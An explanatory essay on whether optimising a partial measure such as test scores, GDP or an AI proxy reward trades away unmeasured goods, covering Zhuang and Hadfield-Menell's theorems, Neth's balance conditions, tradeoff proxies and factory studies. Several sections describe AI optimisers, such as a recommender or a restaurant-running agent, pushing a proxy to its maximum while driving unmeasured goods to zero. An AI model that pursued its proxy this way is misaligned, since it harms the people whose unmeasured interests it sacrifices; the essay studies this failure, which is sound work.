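# When improving a measured good also improves the unmeasured ones

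## Measured goods, unmeasured goods and three kinds of complementarity

People who run schools, firms and governments mostly base decisions on things they can measure, such as test scores, output or income, but they also care about many things they do not measure. A common argument is that improving the measured goods, if pushed hard enough, comes at the expense of the unmeasured ones, because all of them draw on the same limited time, money and attention. The usual reply is that health, wealth, knowledge and wellbeing are complements that reinforce one another, so raising one also raises the others. The dispute matters to economists, philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers, who do not always mean the same thing by "complements".

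The No Child Left Behind Act, a US federal law in force from 2002, held schools to account for test results, chiefly in reading and mathematics. Davis (2006), in *Study: NCLB Leads to Cuts for Some Subjects*, reported that scores had risen and that schools had cut social studies, music and art, drawing on work by the Center on Education Policy, a research organisation in Washington. The Center's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) followed up with a survey of 349 school districts, 44 per cent of which said they had added primary school time for English or mathematics since the law took effect while cutting something else. Districts that cut social studies reduced it from 239 minutes a week to 164 on average. Average weekly cuts were about as large for science, 57 minutes for art and music, and 50 minutes for break time.

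The survey recorded minutes, which the districts reported themselves, and did not test what pupils knew about history. A child who reads fluently gets through a chapter on the Civil War faster than one who has to spell out the words, so she could conceivably learn as much history in 164 minutes as she once learned in 239. The school would then have improved reading, which it measures, while maintaining what pupils learn about history, which it doesn't measure, in less time. Anyone who says that reading and history are complements is hoping for something like this.

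In England the target was the English Baccalaureate, or EBacc, which measures how many pupils take a set of academic subjects up to the age of 16 and how well they do in them. The Curriculum and Assessment Review's *Building a world-class curriculum for all* (2025) concluded that the EBacc had "to some degree" constrained pupils' choices and limited their access to arts and vocational subjects and the time available for them. It recommended abolishing the measure, though it acknowledged that subjects thrive or decline for complicated reasons. The UK government accepted the recommendation in *New curriculum to give young people the skills for life and work*, adding that the EBacc had also failed to encourage pupils to take languages, even though it counted them.

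Gross domestic product (GDP) plays a role for governments like that of test scores in schools. According to the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026), this measure of economic activity slowly became a proxy for the wellbeing of whole societies. In a United Nations statement (2026), Nora Lustig, one of the group's chairs, named health, education and peace among the things GDP misses. The group credits growth with letting governments pay for health systems and schools, and so contributing indirectly to longer lives, fewer infant deaths and more education. But the group also points to Northern America, where output per head grew strongly between 2000 and 2020 while healthy life expectancy stalled in the early 2010s and began to fall before the pandemic, and to Eastern Africa, where biodiversity continued to decline during steady growth. These two regional trends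 are weak evidence about causes, but they show that things GDP leaves out can get worse while it grows.

### One diagram for the basic terms

In each of these cases, someone or something, called the *optimiser*, pursues a target that is a *proxy* for everything that matters. A *measured good* is a thing of value that the target includes, and an *unmeasured good* is one that it leaves out. *True utility* is how good a state of affairs is, taking every good into account.

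A test score is a sign of reading ability, not the ability itself, so a school that drills test technique can raise scores without improving reading, the good it is trying to measure. Such problems fall under the several types of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The argument about complements concerns a simpler case, a proxy that measures some goods accurately and omits the rest. In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth calls this a subset proxy and illustrates it with a diagram of two goods.

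Happiness runs along the horizontal axis (x) and beauty up the vertical one (y), in arbitrary units, and neither can fall below zero. Every point is a possible state of the world. True utility is the plain sum, x + y. Resources are finite, and the model expresses this through a cost: a state is affordable only if

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a good doubles the resources that good requires, so later units need far more than early ones. The states that satisfy the inequality form the *feasible set*, which contains every combination people can achieve with the available resources and knowledge. On a graph, it is a region in the lower left corner whose outer edge bulges away from the origin and meets each axis at about 4.25.

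The arc is the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible combinations at which nobody can raise one good without lowering the other. *Slack* is the distance from the present state up to the frontier, and while there is slack, both goods can rise together. A world at (2, 2) uses 8 of the 20 units in the budget and has plenty of slack, while one at (3, 3) uses 16 and has little. The best feasible state is where the diagonal meets the arc, at roughly 3.32 of each good, for a true utility of about 6.64.

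### A small improvement, a maximum, and two standards of success

Suppose the proxy is happiness alone, because nobody has found a good way to measure beauty. The optimiser starts at (2, 2), where true utility is 4. It first spends the unused budget on happiness and leaves beauty at 2. It can reach (4, 2), which uses the whole budget because 16 + 4 = 20. True utility rises to 6.

At (4, 2) the optimiser has reached the frontier. Happiness can still rise to about 4.25, but gaining that last quarter-unit means losing both units of beauty. The proxy ends at its highest feasible value, with the world at (4.25, 0) and a true utility of 4.25. Neth makes no assumption about the route, and an optimiser might reduce beauty from the first step, but every route to the maximum ends at the same point.

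A report that the proxy has gone up and life has improved therefore leaves many questions unanswered. Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" if, in some neighbourhood of the starting point, raising the proxy also raises true utility. Happiness in the diagram is locally valid at (2, 2) for an optimiser that leaves beauty alone. *Strong optimisation* means pushing the proxy to its highest feasible value or close to it, and a proxy that guides small improvements well may guide strong optimisation poorly. Most everyday experience is of small improvements. A school that gives a little more time to reading has not maximised reading scores, and no country has ever maximised GDP in this sense.

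How well the optimiser has done also depends on the standard of comparison. Moving from (2, 2) to the corner raises true utility slightly, from 4 to 4.25, so it succeeds if the world only has to be better than it was. It fails if the world has to be as good as it could be, because the corner is about 2.4 short of the best feasible state. If the start is (3, 3), where true utility is 6, moving to the corner fails by both standards. *Proxy failure* covers both a shortfall in true utility from the status quo, which Neth measures as "actual proxy loss", and a shortfall from the best feasible state, which Neth measures as "ideal proxy loss".

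The two standards are easy to confuse. Whether an optimiser beats the status quo depends on how bad the status quo was, so GDP is easier to defend if the comparison starts with a poor country than with a rich one. The distance from the best feasible state does not depend on the starting point. For example, one parent may think her daughter's school is better than it was five years ago, and another may think it could be far better, even if they agree on all the facts.

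The diagram's fixed budget comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), which formalized the argument for forced trade-offs. In the diagram, neither good affects the other. However happy people are, a unit of beauty uses the same amount of the budget and adds one unit to true utility. People who appeal to complementarity are in effect objecting that the world is not like this, and they may have any of three separate objections in mind.

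### Three claims under one name

*Complementarity in production* means that having more of one good makes another easier or cheaper to produce. A cook who has the oven hot for bread can bake potatoes beside it at almost no extra cost, and students who read fluently can get through a history lesson faster. This kind of complementarity changes the feasible set, the combinations of goods that people can produce. Suppose that, in a world with 3.32 units of happiness, beauty cost half of what it costs in the original diagram. The money that used to buy 3.32 units of beauty would then buy 4.32, so the frontier would lie further out at that point.

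A claim of complementarity also has a direction. If reading helps a child learn history, it doesn't follow that history helps her learn to read, though both may be true. The difference matters to a school that measures only reading. The first effect means that better reading also helps children with history, which the school doesn't measure, while the second gives the school a reason to teach history, because doing so can improve its reading results.

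Bread and butter are complements in another sense. Butter is worth more to a person who has bread to put it on, but baking more bread doesn't change the dairy's costs. This is *complementarity in preferences*, in which more of one good makes an extra unit of another worth more to people. In the diagram, complementarity in preferences changes how much the points inside the arc are worth without moving the arc.

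Economists can put a number on it. In *Testing and Identifying Substitution and Complementarity Patterns* (2023), a paper on how consumers choose, the complementarity of two goods A and B is the utility of having both, less the sum of the utilities of having each alone:

Γ = U(A and B) − U(A) − U(B).

If a shopper would pay 3 for the bread, 1 for the butter and 6 for the pair, Γ is 2 and the goods are complements. Γ is meaningful only if the numbers measure how strongly she wants each option, not just how she ranks them. Taking the square root of each number preserves the ranking, but the values become about 1.73, 1 and 2.45, which makes Γ negative. Engel and Wellman (2014), in *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence*, address this by tying utility to willingness to pay, so that differences in utility correspond to differences in money.

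They also give an example in which two goods are complements in preferences but not in production. A company buying hard drives may care more about fast access on a large drive than on a small one, because slow access hurts more when there is a lot of data to get through. Capacity and speed are then complements for the buyer. But fast access may be harder for the manufacturer to achieve on a larger drive, so we can't infer what the manufacturer can make from what the buyer wants.

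The remaining claim, that two goods are *correlated*, or tend to occur together, is the weakest and the easiest to check. A survey of a town might find healthier teeth in households that own a piano. Owning a piano does not improve people's teeth, and healthy teeth do not make a piano more enjoyable, but households with money can afford both a piano and a dentist. On the diagram, a correlation describes the cloud of points that people or countries have actually occupied. We cannot tell from the cloud's upward slope alone where the frontier lies or what any point is worth.

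Such a cloud does call for an explanation, and either of the other kinds of complementarity might provide it. One good may help to produce the other, or people may buy the two together because they like them together. A common cause may also lie behind both, as in the piano town. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on how AI could cause a catastrophe, says that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target is some evidence of an association, but does not establish that the policy that does best on the proxy also does best on the target. The correlation concerns outcomes that happened to occur, while an optimiser chooses among policies for their consequences. The paper also says that the opposite conclusion does not follow, and that some proxies may keep working under pressure.

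Health and income, the pair most people have in mind, may well be complements in all three senses, which helps explain why people confuse the three. When the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP says that growth paid for health systems, it is making a claim about production. Its comparison of output and healthy life expectancy in Northern America describes a correlation that broke down. The claim that money is worth more to a person well enough to spend it is about preferences, and doesn't imply that money improves health.

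Suppose a competent optimiser gives weight to only one of two goods, and one of the three claims holds for the pair. Which of the claims would make the optimiser raise the unmeasured good along with the measured one? Would it keep doing so only for the first few steps out of a state with plenty of slack, as far as the frontier, or all the way to the proxy's maximum?

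## The argument that optimising a partial measure forces a trade-off

The pessimistic answer is that a competent optimiser reduces every unmeasured good to the lowest level it can reach. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell prove this from a few assumptions. They call the two parties "human" and "robot", but the mathematics also applies to a ministry or a school board. Neth uses it to discuss a university department that maximises its publication count.

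### The model and its first theorem

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each good that people care about. True utility, U, goes up whenever one number goes up and the others stay the same. A cost function, C, takes the same list, and a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each good also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. In the happiness-and-beauty diagram, C is 2^x + 2^y − 20 and both floors are zero.

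C also rises strictly in every good, so more of any good always takes resources, whatever else is happening. Most of the dispute about complementarity is about this assumption.

The proxy counts J of the L goods, where J is smaller than L, and it rises with each good it counts. The optimiser gradually moves the world through feasible states and eventually brings the proxy to its highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the path it takes.

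Under Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every unmeasured good is at its floor there. Suppose an optimiser that counts only happiness has settled at (4, 2) on the diagram. Cutting beauty from 2 to 1 doesn't change the proxy, which leaves beauty out, but it frees two units of the budget, enough to raise happiness from 4 to about 4.17. The new state is within the budget and has a higher proxy value, so (4, 2) was not the maximum. The same argument rules out any final state in which an unmeasured good is above its floor.

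The proof of Theorem 1 assumes only that reducing the unmeasured good frees some resources and that those resources can increase the measured good at least a little. It doesn't use true utility, so the theorem doesn't show whether the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this state may even be the best available.

### A website that counts half of what matters

Their example is a website that recommends posts or videos. Its designer cares about four goods: advertising revenue (a), the quality of users' engagement (b), the diversity of the content (c) and the wellbeing of the community (d). True utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, which the model represents as

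a² + b² + c² + d² ≤ 100.

Each extra unit of a good uses up more of the limit than the last. We set each floor at zero, because a number's square rises with the number only above zero. The best state then has 5 units of each good, which uses up the limit exactly and gives a true utility of 20.

The designer counts only revenue and engagement, because revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each √50, or about 7.07, and the other two goods are at zero. True utility is then about 14.1.

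A site that shows posts in the order they arrive might start with plenty of diversity and wellbeing but little revenue. The table shows one possible route from there, with made-up starting values.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Unused resources spent | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best state | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
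| Nearly at the maximum | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy's maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

In the last and most wasteful step, the site gives up its last unit of diversity and its last unit of wellbeing for 0.07 more revenue and 0.07 more engagement. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example themselves, true utility also rose, levelled off and then fell, for every pair of goods the designer could have measured.

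### How bad it can get

In these examples, the floors limit the damage. Suppose that beauty in the two-good diagram could go negative, as ugliness, down to −10. An optimiser of happiness would lower beauty to −10, because even extreme ugliness frees a little more of the budget. Happiness would end at 4.32 instead of 4.25, but true utility would end at about −5.7. With a floor of −100, true utility would end at about −95.7.

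Theorem 2 generalises this. For any level of utility u, however low, maximising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of an unmeasured good is low enough and the problem meets a condition called *compactness*. The condition is that, ignoring the floors, the states that are achievable with the available resources and worth at least u form a compact set for every u. Here, a compact set is one that includes its boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unachievable with those resources or bad.

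The proof reuses the shaving trick. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy among the feasible states worth at least u. Shaving an unmeasured good in that state and using the freed resources to increase a measured one raises the proxy above its value in any feasible state worth u or more, so an optimiser that reaches the proxy's maximum must end up below u. The floor has to be low enough that the unmeasured good can still be reduced. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if compactness fails, one can construct a partial proxy and a route to its maximum along which true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

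To find problems that meet the condition, they define the *sensitivity* of a good as the true utility that a little more of it adds, divided by what that little more costs:

sensitivity of good i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ).

Compactness follows if each good's sensitivity falls towards zero as the good increases, if the cost of an extra unit never drops below some positive minimum, and if U and C are both *additively separable*. A separable function is a sum with one term for each good, so the amount of one good never affects the cost or value of another. This rules out complementarity in both production and preferences. A reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for the machine learning conference NeurIPS called separability "an incredibly strong assumption". But separability is only one way to get compactness, and neither theorem needs it.

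The case against partial proxies now has three premises:

1. Every good always uses up scarce resources, however much there is of the others.
2. The optimiser takes the proxy to its maximum.
3. A world with the unmeasured goods at their floors is worse than the one we had.

Theorem 1 follows from the first two assumptions, and the third implies that the final state the theorem describes is bad. Optimists about proxies can reject any of the three, but only one of these objections is about complementarity in production.

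### Goods that pay for themselves

The appeal to complementarity in production is an objection to the first premise. The referee thought the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work" and complained that the paper did little to explain the intuition behind them.

Many things that people call complementarity are still consistent with the premise, though. Suppose that fluent readers can learn in 100 minutes the history that once took them 164. This moves the frontier outwards, so a school could have more of both subjects. But cutting history would still free up to 100 minutes, which a school that wants only higher reading scores could use for reading. The proof of Theorem 1 requires only that cutting history frees some time.

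The first premise fails if, over some range, time spent on the unmeasured good improves the measured one at least as much as spending that time on the measured good directly. Suppose that children who have been outside concentrate so much better that 50 minutes of break time do more for their reading than another 50 minutes of reading lessons would. A school that cared only about reading scores would then keep break, and would cut it only once an extra minute outside raised scores less than an extra minute of lessons. The history example doesn't meet this condition, because there the measured good helps the unmeasured one.

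### Stopping before the maximum

Most optimisers stop early because they lack power or somebody intervenes, and in those cases the second premise is false. Neth points out that the theorems describe the long run and don't specify how soon the damage starts.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a guarantee for small improvements (Theorem 3), which holds under two conditions. The optimiser must be efficient, meaning roughly that it cuts an unmeasured good only when doing so allows more of a measured one. The proxy must also include the J goods with the highest sensitivities at the start. Then, within some neighbourhood of the starting state, every efficient increase in the proxy also increases true utility, because resources move from goods where they do less for people to goods where they do more.

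On the website, the sensitivity of a good is 1 divided by twice its amount. At the start of the table it is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and about 0.08 for diversity and wellbeing, so the designer has, perhaps by luck, picked the right two goods to measure. Moving resources from diversity and wellbeing to revenue and engagement stays worthwhile until all four goods reach 5 and their sensitivities are equal. By the time revenue and engagement are at 7 and the other two at 1, a unit of resources does seven times as much good in diversity or wellbeing, where the optimiser is taking it from, as in revenue or engagement.

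This suggests changing the proxy during optimisation, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps updating it can guarantee one improvement after another. They also consider an optimiser that holds every unmeasured good constant. It would take happiness from (2, 2) to (4, 2) and stop there.

Both remedies are demanding. Another referee of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* objected that nobody can work out the sensitivities without knowing the true utility function, and anyone who knew it could optimise it directly instead of using a proxy. To show the difficulty of holding things constant, the referee gave the example of a growing tree whose height the proxy leaves out, which the optimiser would have to keep cutting back. Neth prefers the more modest rule of stopping when life as a whole starts getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. This rule requires knowing only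 whether life is getting better or worse, but even that can be hard to tell, because the harm may arrive late or have some other cause.

A finance minister who says that no government will maximise GDP is rejecting the second premise. She may well be right, but her defence doesn't depend on health or education being complements of output, and it gets weaker as optimisers get stronger.

### Is the floor worse than where we started?

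Neth gives two reasons why Theorem 2 doesn't supply the third premise. The first is that unmeasured goods may have high floors in practice. The happiness-and-beauty diagram meets the compactness condition, but an optimiser of happiness that starts from (2, 2) ends up slightly better off, because beauty can't fall any further. A law requiring two hours of history a week would have the same effect by raising the floor.

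Neth's other objection is that compactness excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. If nothing can be worse than, say, zero, then every affordable state is worth at least zero, and the affordable states stretch off to infinity because C puts no lower limit on any good. Neth illustrates this by replacing the plain sum x + y with

σ(x + y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)),

which squeezes every value into the range between 0 and 1 while keeping the states in the same order. The best state is still the one with 3.32 of each good, and an optimiser of happiness still ends in the corner. Compactness fails all the same, so Theorem 2 has no bearing on a case that looks just as bad as before.

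The best state can also be one where the unmeasured good is at its minimum. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. A unit of either good uses up the same amount of the limit, but a unit of y adds twice as much utility. Maximising the proxy puts everything into y, which also maximises true utility.

Neth therefore replaces compactness with two conditions that address the third premise directly:

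- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmeasured good is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: some unmeasured good is above its floor today, and every feasible state in which that good is at its floor is worse than today's.

If Minimal Balance holds, the proxy's maximum cannot be the best feasible state. If Actual Balance holds, which implies Minimal Balance, the proxy's maximum is also worse than doing nothing. The diagram satisfies Minimal Balance because the best state includes 3.32 of beauty. No feasible state without beauty has a true utility above 4.25, so Actual Balance holds if the starting state is (3, 3), where true utility is 6, but fails if it is (2, 2), where true utility is 4.

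Neth's two proxy losses measure how badly optimising the proxy fails. From (3, 3), the actual loss is 1.75 and the ideal loss is about 2.4. Finding out how to measure beauty and then optimising for both goods is better than maximising happiness alone, as long as doing so uses up less utility than the ideal loss.

Actual Balance can fail even when maximising the proxy makes things worse. In the website table, maximising the proxy lowers true utility from its starting value of 16 to 14.1. But a site with no diversity could reach about 17.3 by sharing its resources equally among the other three goods, and so could a site with no wellbeing, so neither good meets the condition. True utility falls because maximising the proxy drives both goods to zero at once.

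The case for Actual Balance is that the world is already fairly well-rounded, and that things are usually the way they are for a reason. I think that's plausible for a school, since few parents would give up all history teaching for the last few points on a reading test. It's less obvious for a very poor country with hardly any of the unmeasured goods to lose. Actual Balance also requires only a ranking of states from worse to better. It doesn't depend on how people assign numbers to that ranking, a choice that can turn complements into substitutes when economists calculate Γ.

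### Counting everything with the wrong weights

A natural response is to measure every good. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied what they call *tradeoff proxies*, which include every good but may assign them different values than people do. For example, if people value two goods as 2a + b, a tradeoff proxy might be a + 2b. A tradeoff proxy rises whenever one good increases and the others stay the same, so its maximum always lies on the Pareto frontier.

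However, some points on the frontier may have very low true utility. The paper's Theorem 6.1 shows that, for any bounded feasible set and any level of true utility η below the best attainable, a tradeoff proxy that brings true utility down to η or lower exists if and only if some point on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. In the website example, the frontier includes a state with 10 units of revenue and none of anything else, which has a true utility of 10. Some proxy that rises with all four goods therefore leads to a true utility of 10, which is worse than the 14.1 that came from ignoring two of them.

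Cross and colleagues give the example of an artificial agent that runs a restaurant and has accurate figures for both meals served and customer satisfaction. Because the budget is fixed, buying better ingredients means serving fewer meals. For at least one proxy that includes both measures, the highest-scoring plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

They prove only that such proxies exist, and say they have no estimate of how likely anyone is to end up with one. The effect of ordinary mistakes in the weights depends largely on the shape of the frontier. In the earlier happiness-and-beauty diagram, for example, the two goods matter equally, but a proxy might give happiness too much weight.

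| Weight of happiness to beauty | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
| 2 to 1 | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 |
| 4 to 1 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| 19 to 1 or more | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

Doubling the weight of happiness reduces utility by less than 3 per cent of what is attainable. The frontier bulges outwards, so a small change in the weights moves the best point only slightly along it. But the best point includes no beauty once beauty's weight falls to a nineteenth of happiness's, so giving beauty a very small weight is no better than leaving it out.

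On a straight frontier the same mistakes matter far more. If the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, maximising a proxy that weights the goods 51 to 49 puts everything into the first good, and changing the weights to 49 to 51 moves everything into the second. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot in this position. It has two candidate reward functions, only one of which is correct. The first gives a point for each turn spent on the left-hand square, and the second for each turn on the right-hand square. The robot assigns the first a probability of 50.1 per cent, so it goes left and stays there forever.

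Armstrong argues that this is reasonable if value is linear, so that a second unit of something is always worth as much as the first. We find it alarming because we know that our own values aren't linear, and that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would be a poor exchange. Suppose that true utility on the straight frontier is √x + √y. An even split is then worth about 3.16 and either end about 2.24. If the weights are slightly wrong, maximising a weighted sum of the square roots still gives a result close to the even split, while maximising a weighted sum of the goods themselves leads to one end. When Armstrong gives the robot's rewards very mildly diminishing returns, the robot keeps going back to both squares.

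He also adds squares that serve both reward functions. If one of them gives a reward of 0.7 by the first function and 0.5 by the second, less likely one, the robot goes there, and the reward by the second function rises from 0 to 0.5 a turn. If the best square instead gives 1.5 by the first and −0.1 by the second, the robot still goes there, and the reward by the second function falls below 0. Yet the total is larger, 1.4 against 1.2, as a commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* noticed. Large joint gains therefore don't guarantee an improvement in the good that the optimiser values less, unless that good gets a share of them.

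### A frontier with only one point

Optimising a partial measure is least harmful when one state in the feasible set has the most of everything. Cross and colleagues call a feasible region "sturdy" if no tradeoff proxy can do even partial harm in it. Their theorem implies that a region is sturdy for every possible true utility only if its frontier is a single point, and they consider such regions unnatural. An optimist about complementarity might still say that the real world is close to one, because health, wealth and knowledge all peak together.

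In the simplest case, happiness and beauty each range from 0 to 3 and neither affects the other, so the possible outcomes form a square. The frontier is the single point (3, 3). Maximising any proxy that gives both goods positive weight leads there, however unequal the weights, so getting the weights wrong does no harm. But if the proxy leaves out beauty, happiness reaches its maximum of 3 at every point on the right-hand edge of the square, including (3, 0). Lowering beauty would not raise happiness, so optimising happiness doesn't push beauty down, but it doesn't protect beauty either.

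A slight trade-off would also break the tie on that edge. Suppose each unit of beauty lowers the maximum happiness by 0.01. At full beauty, happiness can reach 2.97, for a true utility of 5.97. An optimiser of happiness alone will give up all three units of beauty to gain the missing 0.03, and true utility will drop to 3. The optimiser would keep all the beauty if its proxy were a weighted sum that gave beauty more than a hundredth of the weight of happiness.

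Leaving beauty out of the measure is harmless only if happiness cannot reach its maximum unless beauty does too. If happiness can never exceed beauty, for example, the possible states no longer fill the square, because the constraint removes the half below the diagonal, including (3, 0). The best state is still (3, 3), but it is now the only one in which happiness reaches 3, so an optimiser that measures only happiness will choose it.

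## Gains for both goods while resources are wasted or growing

When people have been wasting resources, two goods can rise together for years without either one helping the other. In the happiness-and-beauty diagram, a world that moves from (2, 2) to (3, 3) gains a unit of each by using more of its budget. Neither gain causes the other in this model, but someone who saw only that both had risen might conclude that beauty makes people happy, or that happy people make beautiful things.

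Such gains eventually run out. Shovelain (2020), in *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier*, describes a path that goes up and to the right until it meets the frontier and then "skates along" it. In Shovelain's example of a job negotiation that goes well, the employer and applicant start with changes that suit them both. When they have used those up, they argue over something like salary, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The table follows the same path in the diagram, for a world that first reduces waste and then pursues happiness alone.

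| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | Resources used | Beauty lost per unit of extra happiness, for a small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Less waste | 3 | 3 | 16 | 0 |
| Frontier reached | 3.32 | 3.32 | 20 | 1 |
| Along the frontier | 4 | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Further along | 4.2 | 0.7 | 20 | about 11 |
| Happiness at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 20 | no further gain possible |

The first two rows don't show the trade-offs that appear in the later ones. A government with records from only the early years would see both goods rising together and could not work out from those records how much of one it would later have to give up to get more of the other.

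Slack doesn't guarantee that the unmeasured good will rise, either. An optimiser that counts only happiness can go straight from (2, 2) to (4, 2). For beauty to rise as well, someone has to pursue it, or the same repair has to improve both goods. A school that stops losing ten minutes a day to pupils looking for their classroom can give five minutes each to reading and history, but if inspectors judge it on reading, it may well give reading all ten.

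### Whether factories have to choose

Researchers in operations management, the study of how firms run their production, have argued about this for decades. In the 1960s Wickham Skinner of Harvard Business School attacked the habit of judging factories on cost alone, and his work became the basis of a trade-off theory. According to the summary in *Lasting Improvements in Manufacturing Performance* (Ferdows and De Meyer, 1990), a factory that is already about as efficient as its industry allows can improve one of cost, quality, dependability or flexibility only by making the others worse. The theory makes an exception for factories with slack, such as a poor layout, obsolete machines or bad suppliers.

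By the 1980s some factories seemed to be doing well on every measure at once. Ferdows and De Meyer mention Yamazaki's machine tool factory in Britain, which offered four times as many models as was normal in the industry, in a third of the time, at a quality that reportedly matched or beat the high Japanese standard. They didn't think slack fully explained this. They proposed the *sand cone*, in which managers work on quality first, then on dependability as well, then on speed as well, and only then on cutting costs directly. Each layer rests on the ones below, which have to keep widening as the cone gets taller. In their illustration, a factory might have to improve quality by 40 per cent, dependability by 25 and speed by 15 to cut costs by 10.

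The order matters because, on their account, a factory that looks for the causes of its defects learns how its production works, and this knowledge later helps it deliver more reliably and change products faster. A factory that starts by cutting costs learns much less. So managers who concentrate on quality also reduce costs, while those who concentrate on costs reduce them at the expense of quality.

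Ferdows and De Meyer tested the trade-off theory using a survey in which 167 large European manufacturers reported how much their performance had changed between 1985 and 1987. They looked at four measures: quality, punctual delivery, the speed of developing new products, and unit cost. They found that 62 per cent of the companies had improved on two or more. If trade-offs were the rule, they reasoned, companies that had improved on just one should have been the most numerous.

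This is weaker evidence against trade-offs than it sounds. With four goods, a company on the frontier can improve three by letting the fourth get worse, so gains on two or three measures don't contradict Skinner. The average changes somewhat resemble this pattern. Companies reported that quality had improved by 9 per cent, punctual delivery by 8 and development speed by 6, while unit cost had not changed.

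The figures also don't show that better quality caused the other gains. If each measure had a 46 per cent chance of improving, independently of the others, about 62 per cent of companies would improve on at least two by chance. Gains in quality were only weakly correlated with gains in delivery (0.17) and development speed (0.19), and quality and unit cost were almost uncorrelated (0.04).

The comparison of what companies had done gives the sand cone more support. Companies with above-average gains in quality, punctuality, development speed or stock turnover had emphasised "zero defects" programmes more than companies with no gains on those measures. But programmes that gave workers more responsibility for planning were associated with better quality and punctuality, and with a failure to cut unit costs. A follower of Skinner would call that a trade-off, while Ferdows and De Meyer suggest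 that the savings hadn't arrived yet. A survey covering two years can't show which explanation is right.

They also never measured slack. They assumed that most of the companies had none, because the sample was mostly big firms that were doing well. Yet among companies that had improved on several measures, cost and delivery had improved more often than quality, which isn't what the sand cone predicts. They conceded that this might be because most of these firms were still getting rid of slack. In that case, the joint gains are also consistent with Skinner's theory.

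### Two frontiers for one factory

In *On theory in operations management*, Schmenner and Swink (1998) offered a way to reconcile the two camps by giving each factory two frontiers. The *asset frontier* is the best a factory could do with its buildings and machines. The *operating frontier* lies inside it and is the best the factory can do under its current methods.

If the bakers in a bakery with one oven ignore their own timetable, the bakery is inside its operating frontier, and it can bake more and better loaves just by keeping to the timetable. If they follow a clumsy timetable perfectly, the bakery is on its operating frontier, but a better timetable will move the frontier outwards and again allow more and better loaves. Once the oven is full all night and the timetable is as good as it can be, the bakery is at its asset frontier. It can then produce more bread only by baking each loaf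 for less time or buying another oven.

Both theories can therefore be true, of different factories or of one factory at different times. Trade-offs should get harsher as a factory approaches its asset frontier. Testing this prediction requires knowing how far each factory is from its frontiers, which surveys of what managers think has improved don't measure.

Rosenzweig and Easton (2010), in *Tradeoffs in Manufacturing*, combined two decades of studies and concluded that manufacturers, on average, do not report trade-offs among quality, delivery, flexibility and cost. The result varied with how each study defined its variables, what unit it examined, and whether firms had implemented improvement schemes. Rosenzweig and Easton also warn that most of the studies are cross-sectional, meaning they compare factories at a single point in time.

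The warning is important because such a comparison can hide a trade-off that every factory faces. Suppose the diagram's axes are quality and low cost instead of happiness and beauty, and three factories stand at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Quality and low cost are perfectly correlated across the three, but all of them face the same frontier, and the best-run one has nearly reached it. We would expect the average finding if most factories have slack, and we can learn little from it about the few that don't.

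### Consultants in the textile mills of Mumbai

An experiment that improves a factory's management can show how much slack the factory has. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues began one in 2008 at large textile firms around Mumbai. *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, describes factory floors that were often dirty and disorganised, and yarn stores that frequently had no formal system. Oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours were so common that, on average, 19 per cent of the workforce was employed in checking and mending cloth.

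The researchers randomly divided 17 firms, with 28 plants in total, into 11 that would receive free consulting and 6 for comparison. Consultants first spent about 15 days in each plant, including the comparison plants, measuring its performance and recommending changes. For the next four months they worked only with the 11 firms, spending about 15 days a month in each plant, to introduce practices from a list of 38. These included keeping the floor tidy, recording defects by type and reviewing the records every day, and paying workers and managers partly by performance.

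Output in the treated plants rose by 9.4 per cent. Quality defects fell by roughly half according to J-PAL, or by 43 per cent according to the researchers' journal article. The plants also held less inventory, such as yarn, and their productivity rose by 16.6 per cent within the first year. The researchers estimated that these changes raised each plant's annual profits by about $325,000. If the mills had been on a frontier, they could have produced more and better cloth only by giving up something else.

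Whether this counts as slack depends on what the managers knew, since the feasible set depends on knowledge as well as resources. Many firms did not record their defects because they did not believe it would be profitable, so those gains were available all along. But firms had often never heard of daily factory meetings or inventory norms, and in those cases the consultants moved the frontier by bringing new knowledge. The distinction matters less for Schmenner and Swink, since either way the mills got closer to what their looms could do.

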